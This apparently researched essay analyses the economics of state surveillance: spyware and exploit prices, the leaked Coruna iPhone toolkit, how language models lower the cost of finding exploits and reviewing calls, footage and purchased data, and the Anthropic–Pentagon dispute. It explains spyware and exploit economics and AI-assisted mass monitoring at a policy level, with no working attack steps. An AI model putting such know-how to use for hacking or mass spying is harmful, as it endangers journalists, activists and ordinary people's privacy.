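| NSO, 2016 | $1.15 million | First 10 iPhones, with installation | $115,000 |
| NSO, 2016 | $800,000 | 100 more phones | $8,000 |
| NSO, 2018–2020 | $7 million | 15 phones at a time | $467,000 per place |
| Intellexa, 2022 | About $8 million | 100 infections, 10 at a time | $80,000 |

An agency that already owned NSO's system in 2016 paid $8,000 to $15,000 per target. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) puts an additional Predator infection at about €9,000. AI research agents compiled that survey, so its figures need some caution, but this one is close to NSO's. At $8,000 a phone, $100 million would pay for surveillance of 12,500 more people, which is more than enough to cover a country's opposition politicians and journalists but far too few for mass surveillance.

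Much of the price is probably profit. NSO's charge for each additional phone fell from $15,000 to $8,000 for larger orders, which looks like a bulk discount rather than a reflection of the work involved. CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* reports that NSO's customers used a single flaw in WhatsApp to attack 1,223 targets in 51 countries, and that NSO made $40 million in profit from it, or about $33,000 per target. As with the phone companies' tracking fees, the seller largely sets the price of each additional target. A cheaper competitor could lower that price, and a government that finds its own exploits doesn't pay it at all.

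Police who can get hold of the phone itself pay much less. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, the FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 to get into one iPhone. Two years later, police could buy a device called GrayKey for $15,000 and use it to unlock 300 phones, or $50 per phone. They still have to seize each phone, and the owner usually notices.

### What it costs to use an exploit

Brokers buy exploits from the people who find them and resell them to governments and spyware companies. According to the survey, public prices for an iPhone exploit rose from at most $250,000 in 2012 to $2 million in 2019. In 2024, the Dubai broker Crowdfense offered between $5 million and $7 million for one.

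These are advertisements, and the survey says that brokers have usually paid 30 to 70 per cent of what they advertise. The Russian broker Operation Zero offered $20 million in 2023, several times what its competitors were advertising, as SecurityWeek noted. Yet it paid Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, only $1.3 million for eight exploits, or about $160,000 each. (Williams had stolen them, and they were not necessarily complete chains for breaking into an iPhone, so the price may have been unusually low.)

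A spyware company also has to keep finding new exploits. NSO's research unit spent $52 million in 2023 and $59 million in 2024, according to trial testimony reported in *Seven things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*.

An exploit is a fixed cost, but only until somebody discovers it and the phone's maker fixes the flaw. Suppose a replacement costs E and each use has a probability p of exposing the exploit. If the other costs of each target come to c, then the expected cost of one more target is

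c + pE.

With a $5 million exploit and a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure, each use costs an extra $5,000 on average. An agency that tried to hack a million people this way would use up about 1,000 exploits, worth $5 billion, if it could find that many. The risk of discovery therefore limits mass hacking more than the price of any single exploit does. Anyone who catches spyware in use raises the chance of exposure. Apple does this by warning people it believes spyware customers have targeted. A 2026 round of warnings reached users in 110 countries, according to The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026).

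### Lawful hacking

In *Lawful Hacking* (2014), Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued that police should access encrypted conversations by hacking suspects' devices. The FBI wanted a law that would make internet companies build wiretapping features into their software. The four replied that such a feature would add a security hole to everybody's software, while police could instead use flaws that large programs already contain. Hacking also takes separate work for each suspect, so police would be unlikely to do it to a whole population. The four wanted police hacking to require warrants and follow specific legal rules.

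The main objection is that an agency that relies on a flaw has a reason to keep it secret. If it hides an iPhone flaw so that it can hack 1,000 suspects, every other iPhone stays open to any criminal or foreign spy who finds the same flaw. To address this, the four proposed that police report each flaw to the software's maker as soon as they find or buy it, then use it until the fix arrives. They expected police to still have enough usable flaws, since fixes take time and many people are slow to install them.

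Recent cases suggest that they were right about the delay. The Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found that someone had infected a Serbian student activist's iPhone with Pegasus in December 2025 and January 2026. The attack apparently used a flaw that Apple had fixed in April 2025. A duty to report would still make hacking more expensive, because police would pay the full price of an exploit for a shorter period of use, and some brokers might refuse to sell to them.

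Reporting flaws doesn't help much if the hacking tools leak. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces one set of tools, with 23 exploits for iPhones, through three groups of users in 2025. In February, a spyware company's customer used parts of it on chosen targets. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected iPhones in one area. By the end of the year, Chinese criminals had put it on fake financial websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited.

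Google could not establish how Coruna changed hands. According to CyberScoop, the security company iVerify has "some evidence" that Coruna is a leaked American government tool. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) ties it directly to Williams's thefts. In February 2026, a court sentenced Williams to seven years in prison.

Apple had fixed one of the main flaws Coruna exploited in January 2024, so by the time the criminals used it, they had no secret to protect. The pE in the formula had fallen to zero, and they could attack as many outdated phones as they could lure to their websites. They used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices. Even if they had paid $1.3 million for it, the amount Williams received for all eight exploits, the cost would have been $31 per phone. According to The Hacker News (2026), iVerify called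 this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones. The argument that hacking must remain targeted holds only for exploits that are still secret.

### People who are worth the price

A high price gives the least protection to the people most at risk. A ruler facing imminent exposure by a newspaper will gladly pay $8,000 to read its editor's messages, and would probably pay $1 million.

Advocates of raising costs can reply that cheap surveillance would be worse for dissidents too, because a government could read their messages, and those of all their friends and supporters, as easily as everyone else's. When each phone is expensive to break into, even a determined government has to choose a few members of a movement to target, and each attack may leave evidence that researchers can find and publish.

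The known cases fit this reply. In Serbia, the SHARE Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that at least 14 people had been targets of advanced spyware since the start of 2026. They included student protesters, activists, a member of parliament and a local councillor, and the attacks coincided with local elections in March. At NSO's old price for additional phones, 14 targets would cost $112,000. As far as anyone knows, the attackers did not hack the whole student movement, but hacking a few people may have been enough for their purposes. Someone also put Android spyware on a student's phone after police had confiscated it during questioning. SHARE found the same spyware on the phone of another person, whose private messages a pro-government television channel had disclosed live on air.

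Attackers chose the same kinds of targets in other cases. Amnesty International's *“Intellexa Leaks” investigation provides further evidence of spyware threats to human rights* (2025) cites forensic evidence that someone used Predator against the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis in 2021. In El Salvador, attackers used Pegasus against journalists and other staff at the news organisation El Faro.

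The worldwide total is uncertain. In 2021 a group of news organisations reported on a list of 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected. NSO denied that governments had targeted the numbers with Pegasus, according to OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds*. *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*, by Davis Polk, which represented WhatsApp, reports that NSO executives later admitted in court to using WhatsApp to install spyware on up to tens of thousands of phones. Even 50,000 phones would be only one for every 60,000 people who use WhatsApp today, so nearly everyone has escaped this kind of attack.

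But a hacked phone also exposes the people who write to its owner. If a journalist's phone contains conversations with 400 people, an $8,000 infection reveals part of each person's correspondence at a cost of $20 per person. A source can use a secure app on an updated phone and still have their messages read on the journalist's phone. Deleting old messages limits the damage, but it doesn't protect messages that arrive while the spyware is running.

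The price of hacking therefore protects a movement's ordinary members fairly well but hardly protects its leaders. They need defences that block attacks, or a legal system that punishes whoever sold the attack.

### WhatsApp v. NSO

Meta's WhatsApp sued NSO in California over the 2019 attack on its users. In December 2024 the court found that NSO had broken federal and Californian computer-crime laws as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. The following May a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.25 million in punitive damages, as Villegas Bravo (2025) reported for EPIC. In October 2025 the judge ruled the punitive damages excessive and cut them to $4 million, but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users again (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

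Spread over 1,223 targets, the jury's award would have come to about $137,000 each, four times NSO's profit per target. The reduction cut that to about $3,600 each. NSO was spending around $10 million a month, so the reduced total was less than two weeks' spending. The company could treat damages of this size as a business expense and pass them on to its customers.

The ban could cost NSO more than the damages, because it blocks one of the most useful routes into people's phones, but it has been difficult to enforce. In June 2026 Meta said it had stopped new attempts by NSO to trick WhatsApp users into opening malicious links, and asked the court to hold NSO in contempt (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). The judge refused in October because Meta would not say in detail how its engineer had linked 23 new accounts to NSO (Smalley, *Judge denies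 WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026). Meta withheld the details because spyware companies could use them to avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Proving one attack in court can make later attacks harder to catch, which lowers p for every spyware company.

Victims have found it harder to sue NSO than WhatsApp did. On 30 September 2026, a federal court in California dismissed the El Faro journalists' case against the company, and the journalists intend to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

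Evidence against the sellers may become stronger. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) found from leaked training videos that Intellexa could connect remotely to its customers' Predator systems. Amnesty argues that a company directly involved in operating its spyware could be liable for abuses. This access should also worry Intellexa's customers, since the company's staff could see whom those customers were watching.

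### What AI does to the price

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models would remove the choice Herley described between scalable attacks and ones that need research on each victim. Their model of an attack for profit is

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and building the exploit.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works the same way on every victim because studying each one would take too much human work. A language model could read every victim's messages and look for the secret each one would pay the most to keep.

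Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave a model each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone the employee was writing to. Without further help, the model found that one man was having an affair with a colleague. To do so, it had to infer from scattered remarks about groceries and meetings which woman was his wife. Processing all the emails cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that would be $20 per employee, too much for an indiscriminate attack in 2025 but very little for an agency that had already paid $8,000 to infect the phone.

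The software the criminals installed with Coruna did a crude version of this, searching victims' notes for terms such as "bank account". Some comments in its code looked to Google as if a language model had written them. If criminals used a language model for the search too, they could look for anything a person might want to hide.

Carlini and colleagues also used a model to look for flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser. It flagged 54, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19 of them, three of which were serious. Running the model cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw, not counting the researchers' time. Attackers had mostly ignored these extensions because so few people use them. AI could make it worthwhile to attack apps that only a small community relies on.

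In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues thought that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular, well-protected software. Less than a year later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

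Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit for a known one. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit-building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, software that had already been heavily checked, including with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

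AI is therefore likely to lower E, the cost of replacing an exploit, and so the expected cost per target. It can also reduce c, because a one-click attack needs a message that the victim will believe, and a language model can tailor one to each person. The ability to exploit known flaws is especially useful just after a fix is published, because the fix draws attention to the flaw while many phones still have it. The Serbian activist's phone, for example, was apparently vulnerable to a known flaw for eight months.

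### Stronger phones and the price in 2026

The same models help defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said such models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. When a company fixes a flaw, it protects everyone who installs the update, and attackers have to find a flaw the company missed. Restricting a powerful model gives defenders time to search first, but only until someone else releases an equally good one. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

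Better hardware can make a class of flaws harder to use. Many exploits trick a program into reading or changing memory that it shouldn't touch. The iPhone 17, which Apple released in September 2025, labels each small block of memory with one of 16 tags and checks that a program has the right tag before it uses a block. An attacker who has to guess the tag will usually get it wrong, and a wrong guess stops the program and can leave a trace for investigators. This raises both p and the cost of building an exploit. Attackers will look for ways to avoid guessing, and older phones don't have the protection.

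People who expect to be targets can also switch on Lockdown Mode, an iPhone setting that turns off features attackers often use. Google found that Coruna stopped its attack if a phone was in Lockdown Mode. Android and WhatsApp have similar settings. These settings are free but make a phone less convenient, so most people will leave them off. For a journalist, though, they are among the few defences that can still protect someone important enough to attack.

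Apple also competes with the brokers. In October 2025 it doubled its top reward for reporting an attack comparable to commercial spyware to $2 million, and bonuses, including one for getting past Lockdown Mode, can more than double that (Schneier, 2025, *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*). Crowdfense advertised more, but if brokers pay 30 to 70 per cent of their offers, a researcher might earn about as much from Apple.

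No reliable 2026 price for a new iPhone exploit is public. *Confirmed Historical Prices* says that Operation Zero cut its $20 million offer to $2.5 million in August 2025, but the article it cites is about a new company offering $20 million. In September 2026, Apple fixed a zero-day used in highly sophisticated targeted attacks, only the second that year, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks*. This could mean such exploits have become scarce and expensive, or that attackers have become better at hiding them.

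The price of breaking into outdated phones has clearly fallen. iVerify found 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 scans consumers ran with its free tool in 2026. About three-quarters of all its detections involved criminals using Coruna or a similar set of tools called DarkSword. "One in 900 is a dragnet number, not a targeting number," the head of another security company told Smalley. iVerify sells protection against spyware, and the rate for all phones could be lower because people who scan their phones may have reason to worry. DarkSword had also passed between several spyware companies and suspected state groups from November 2025, according to a Google report quoted in *The Proliferation of DarkSword*.

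Commercial spyware such as Pegasus accounted for the remaining quarter. If consumers' phones had the same mix, that would be roughly 0.3 infections per 1,000 scans. In 2024 iVerify found Pegasus on 2.5 of every 1,000 devices, but many of its users then were likely targets, so the lower rate doesn't show that governments are hacking fewer people.

An attacker may have to pay millions for a way into a fully updated iPhone, while criminals can break into an old one for a few dollars. Most owners can make their phones more expensive to break into by installing updates promptly. But some phones are too old to receive updates, and many of their owners can't easily afford a new one.

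## AI review of camera footage, messages and purchased data

Tapped cables, hacked phones and street cameras produce far more material than an agency's staff can read, hear or watch. This shortage of staff time protected people even where the law and encryption didn't. Bankston and Soltani's 2014 estimates of the cost of location tracking left out the cost of reviewing what was collected, but that cost mattered more for conversations and video, which software could not then understand. Language models can now do much of this review, and an agency that uses them may not need to collect anything new.

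### Surveillance and spying

Schneier returned to his example of the private detective in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) to explain what AI would change. In his terms, surveillance gives a record of where you went, whom you called and what you bought, while spying reveals what you said. (Most writers call both of them surveillance.)

Computers made surveillance of locations, phone numbers and purchases cheap because ordinary software can sort such data. Conversations were harder to monitor because, even after an agency tapped a phone or infected it with Pegasus spyware, someone had to listen and work out what the speakers meant. Keyword searches were a poor substitute, since people who know a censor is looking for one word can use another.

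A language model can reduce an hour-long meeting to a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic. An analyst can then ask a question about the conversations without reading them. Schneier's examples include who has discussed a subject in the past month, whether someone was told to do what they did, and who is planning to attend a protest. A model could also map an organisation by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then looking for those who pass the instructions on. An agency that has kept its recordings can ask the same questions about last year. Schneier concedes in *AI and Spying* (2025) that these systems miss important things and get others wrong. Human listeners do too, and a model, unlike a human listener, can be copied a million times.

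According to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas under a programme called SOMALGET and kept the recordings for 30 days. If each resident made ten minutes of calls a day, people would need about 53,000 hours to listen to one day's recordings. At an FBI agent's $50 an hour, that would cost $2.7 million, which gives an idea of how much AI review could save.

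Companies price language models by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. At 150 words a minute, the day's calls contain about 640 million tokens, which a model could process for $64 at ten cents per million. Transcribing the calls first, at an assumed ten cents per hour of speech, would bring the day's total to about $5,400, or one five-hundredth of the cost of human listeners. At that rate, the NSA could review every call for $6 per resident per year, less than the $11 for storing them.

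### A hundred million cameras

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar estimate for video. Patel assumed that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that a good openly available model charges ten cents per million tokens. The sum goes as follows:

1. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so taking one frame every ten seconds gives 3.15 million frames per camera.
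2. At 1,000 tokens a frame, each camera produces 3.15 billion tokens.
3. At ten cents per million tokens, reading them costs $315 per camera.
4. For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion a year.

A guard paid $50 an hour to watch 20 screens around the clock would cost about $21,900 per camera a year, or 70 times as much as AI review. But AI review would still cost $31.5 billion, two-fifths of what the United States spent on all its intelligence agencies in 2020. Patel's argument depends on that cost falling, and Patel assumes the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year.

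| Year | Tenfold yearly fall | Per camera | 13-fold yearly fall | Per camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $31.5 billion | $315 | $31.5 billion | $315 |
| 2027 | $3.2 billion | $32 | $2.4 billion | $24 |
| 2028 | $315 million | $3.15 | $187 million | $1.87 |
| 2029 | $32 million | $0.32 | $14 million | $0.14 |
| 2030 | $3.2 million | $0.03 | $1.1 million | $0.01 |

Patel suggests that by 2030 the government might be able to understand what is happening everywhere in the country for less than it costs to remodel the White House.

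Epoch AI's figure is relevant here because describing a street doesn't get harder from year to year, so the watcher needs only a fixed level of ability. If the figure applied to Patel's model, the price would have fallen from ten cents per million tokens in March 2026 to about one and a half cents by December, and the national bill to about $4.6 billion. But the trend is an average over many tests, and four years at that rate would mean a 28,000-fold fall. Prices also differ widely between models. An agency that chose a model costing $1 per million tokens would pay $315 billion at Patel's frame rate.

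The rate of one frame every ten seconds is also a guess, and a car could drive past a camera or a person could walk through a door between frames. Taking a frame every second would multiply the cost by ten. But nothing moves in front of most cameras for most of the day, so a simple motion detector could discard perhaps nine frames in ten, roughly canceling the increase.

### What the camera estimate leaves out

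Patel counts only the cost of reading the frames. The watcher must also get the frames, send them somewhere, store them and deal with whatever the model finds. The next table adds rough, assumed prices for these steps. Each frame takes up 100 kilobytes. Sending a gigabyte costs five cents, and storing it costs one cent a month. The model writes 50 tokens about each frame, at 40 cents per million tokens. Each camera produces one alert a month, and someone paid $50 an hour spends ten minutes checking it.

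| Yearly cost per camera | 2026 | 2028, if AI gets ten times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the frames | $315 | $3 |
| Writing notes on them | $63 | $1 |
| Sending the pictures | $16 | $16 |
| Storing the last 30 days | $3 | $3 |
| Checking alerts | $100 | $100 |
| Total | $497 | $123 |

On these assumptions, the national bill falls from about $50 billion to $12 billion in two years, which is still far above Patel's figure of $300 million. By then four-fifths of the money pays people to check alerts, so an even cheaper model would make little difference. If every camera produced one alert a day instead of one a month, checking them would take about three million people working full time and cost about $300 billion a year.

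An agency can avoid some of these costs. It could run the model inside the camera and send only the notes, which would total less than a gigabyte per camera each year. It could also drop alerts and store the notes to search when something happens. Its staff costs would then depend on the number of searches instead of the number of cameras.

The cost of getting access to the footage is harder to estimate. Most of these cameras belong to homes, shops and offices, and many probably store their recordings on site. If it took an hour's work to find each owner, get permission and connect the camera, the one-off cost would be $5 billion. The agency would do better to approach a company that already receives footage from millions of cameras, because a single agreement could cover them all. Ring and Flock have such footage and records. Access is therefore a large per-target cost if owners keep their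 own recordings, but a fixed cost if they send them to a company.

### What such tools do now

Some intelligence services already search video by describing what they want to find. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* article that draws on information from Israel, Iran and Russia. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while the new ones let an officer search for two men handing a bag to each other, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a recently repainted vehicle. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," said a European official whose country uses the technology in its cities.

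The official's enthusiasm doesn't tell us how often the searches are wrong. But they do change what a careful person can do to avoid being followed. Changing clothes or repainting a car used to be a cheap way of losing a watcher, and now it may attract one. (Finding out who the person in the picture is takes face recognition, which is a separate technology.)

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software from the data-analysis company Palantir to link government and commercial records about people. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains what language models add to such systems. The older software matched names or telephone numbers across two datasets, and analysts had to sort the information into categories first. Language models can process reports, transcripts and posts without that sorting. They can infer a writer's politics from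 text that doesn't mention politics, and sometimes identify the person behind a pseudonym. An analyst can ask for everyone with a given characteristic, such as being likely to join a protest against ICE or to organise an anti-abortion rally.

### False alarms

When a model searches everybody's messages for a few dangerous people, most of the people it flags may be innocent, and cheaper computing doesn't obviously solve this problem. Suppose that 3,000 people in a population of 300 million are planning serious violence, and that the model flags 99 per cent of the plotters (its recall) and 1 per cent of innocent people. It will flag 2,970 plotters and about three million innocent people, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is about 0.1 per cent.

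If an agent needs ten hours to clear each person, clearing 3 million people will take 30 million hours, or a year's work for about 11,500 FBI agents. The FBI had 13,785 agents in total at the time of the Jones ruling.

The agency could use a second model to check the people flagged by the first. Reading another million tokens about each of three million people would cost only $300,000 at ten cents per million tokens. Suppose each check keeps 99 per cent of the remaining plotters and clears 99 per cent of the remaining innocent people, regardless of the earlier checks' mistakes. Two more checks would then cut roughly three million false alarms to about 300. If every model wrongly flags the same tenth of those innocent people, however, about 300,000 false alarms would remain.

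| Checks | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people flagged, unrelated errors | Innocent people flagged, one in ten deceives every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,970 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 2 | 2,940 | 30,000 | 327,000 |
| 3 | 2,911 | 300 | 300,000 |

The less favourable case seems more realistic. A crime novelist researching poisons, or a teenager who jokes about bombs, may look dangerous to every model because every model reads the same messages. Other evidence might clear them, such as where they have been, what they have bought and what their friends say about them. Cheap second checks can therefore save investigators much work, but only by looking much further into the lives of three million innocent people.

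The agency would not know its error rate either. Just Security points out that when a model flags someone who never attacks anybody, no one can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack. This is less of a problem when searching for past events than when making predictions. If a model reports that a red van passed a bank at three o'clock, an officer can check the footage.

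Analysts may also trust the model too much. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. An analyst may lose their career for ignoring a correct flag from the model, but will often face no consequences for acting on a wrong one.

False alarms overwhelm investigators only if the government investigates the people it flags. If an agency automatically refuses them visas or adds them to a watchlist, the errors harm the people wrongly flagged instead.

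### Data for sale

American agencies can buy much of the material for such searches from data brokers, companies that collect and resell records from apps, shops and other businesses. Carpenter and Chatrie require a warrant when the government compels a company to hand over location records. According to Just Security, agencies take the view that this requirement doesn't apply when they buy the data. They also don't have to explain to a judge why any particular person is in a dataset they buy.

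The Pentagon has acknowledged buying such data but has not said how much. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. Some of the records include people's browsing history or the contents of their messages. No human staff could read that many records, but if a record averages 50 tokens, a model could read each day's additions for $500,000 at Patel's price, or about $180 million a year.

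During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate civil rights, anti-war and women's groups. It kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 files for each agent, which is close to the Stasi's ratio of people to informers. At the FBI pay rate used in Bankston and Soltani's study, the agents would cost nearly $200 million a year, or about $2,000 per file. A language model could read a million tokens about each of those 100,000 people for $10,000 in total. It couldn't infiltrate their meetings, but an agency has less need to do so if it can buy their locations and browsing history.

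In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred federal agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate did not take it up, and a similar bill is pending. Under a 2024 policy framework, intelligence agencies are supposed to take more care with "sensitive" purchased data, but each agency decides what is sensitive. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Its replacement requires agencies to respect Americans' privacy and civil liberties but does not specify how.

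### Section 702

The contents of messages come mostly from foreign-intelligence programmes. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies require communications companies in the United States to hand over the calls and messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures but not the individual targets. There were nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security. When targets write to Americans, the agencies collect the Americans' messages too, and the NSA has refused to say how many. If each target corresponded with only ten Americans, the database could hold messages from up to 3.5 million Americans.

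Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs intelligence collection, goes further. It allows agencies to collect in bulk abroad without naming a target and without a judge's supervision, as they did in the SOMALGET programme.

Several rules limit what agencies may do with the Americans' messages they collect, and each takes a little work per person. Just Security argues that language models weaken them:

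- An analyst who searches for an American has to enter a name, email address or other identifier, which the system records. A model that searches by meaning can answer the question "who is organising the protest?" with an American's name that nobody typed in.
- Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must file a request. A model may be able to work it out from the rest of the report.
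- Agencies must delete most information about Americans after five years unless a senior official agrees in writing that it has intelligence value. A model can draft justifications by the million, and an official can't read a million justifications.

An agency could fix some of this by making its software record every American whose messages a model retrieves, not only those an analyst looked up. The public can't tell whether any agency does so, because any analysis the special court has done of AI use under Section 702 is classified.

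Officials consider Section 702 vital for preventing terrorist attacks and catching foreign spies, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The program targets foreigners abroad. Language models could help analysts understand slang and hints that older software misses. A warrant requirement for searching Americans' messages would slow investigations most at the start, when agents rarely have probable cause. The government compels nobody to provide the data it buys, and a company or a foreign spy service could buy the same records. The Pentagon's chief technology officer says the law and the department's policies already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans.

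Critics reply that this depends on what counts as mass surveillance. Just Security observes that the government doesn't count its data purchases or its foreign-intelligence programmes. Patel points out that the NSA once collected nearly every American's phone records under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation, on the theory that some of them might become relevant. The FBI has searched databases containing Section 702 material millions of times for information about Americans. The special court found that the FBI's violations of the rules were "persistent and widespread". They included searches for people arrested at protests and checks on political donors.

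The government's point about other buyers is true but doesn't settle much, because a marketing company that buys somebody's location history can't arrest them. The dispute over warrants is directly about per-target cost. If the FBI wanted to make a million searches and each application took an agent ten hours, the paperwork would keep about 3,800 agents busy all year. The FBI would have to give up most of the searches, which is why officials object to a warrant requirement and why its supporters want one.

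Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to extend it, but collection continues under a one-year certification that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved in March. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA wrote to Congress in November asking it to restore the law. As of 18 November, it was unclear whether the annual defence bill would include an extension. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress takes office.

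### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An agency that has the data still needs a model to read it, and the model's maker can refuse to supply one. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarising the later court opinion, reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on 26 February.

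The next day President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. The Pentagon contract at stake was worth up to $200 million. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also bars other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

The Pentagon used two laws to do this, and the courts have disagreed about them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's speech and ordered the Pentagon to remove it, according to a CNN report quoted by CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a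 supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised national-security work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

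The refusal doesn't seem to have hindered the Pentagon much. In March its AI chief said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing Claude, which the military was then using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. By September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) cites an October BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, somewhat later than planned.

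The Pentagon hasn't said what the change cost. If it cost $200 million, the maximum value of the original contract, that would be 67 cents for each of 300 million Americans. The Pentagon would pay this once, whether it then examined one person's records or everybody's. The refusal raised the fixed cost but not the per-target cost.

The dispute with Anthropic may also have made the next refusal easier for the government to work around. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that the department now wants several. If one supplier objects, the Pentagon can then give the work to another. The government's own computer systems may be a bigger obstacle for now. One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, where the official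 could not build AI agents.

A refusal can still have effects that don't appear in the price. Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to purchased data, and OpenAI has said that its agreement with the Pentagon bans mass domestic surveillance, though the ban covers only what the contract defines as such. Patel thinks that Anthropic helped to set a norm. But the punishment was also a warning to other companies, whose directors may decide that being labelled a supply-chain risk would be too damaging.

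Patel thinks the Pentagon could reasonably decline to buy from a company that might cut it off in the middle of a war over an ambiguous term like "mass surveillance". But Patel objects to the government trying to damage the company for refusing to sell on the government's terms.

Patel also doubts that refusals can work for long, even if every leading company joins in. Developers publish some models as "open weights", which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Patel expects open models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest, and the government could then run one of those. It might not have to wait that long to analyze street camera footage, since Patel based the $31.5 billion estimate on the price of an existing open model. Patel admits to having no real answer, but wants laws that limit how the government may use AI to watch people, which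 would apply whichever model an agency ran.

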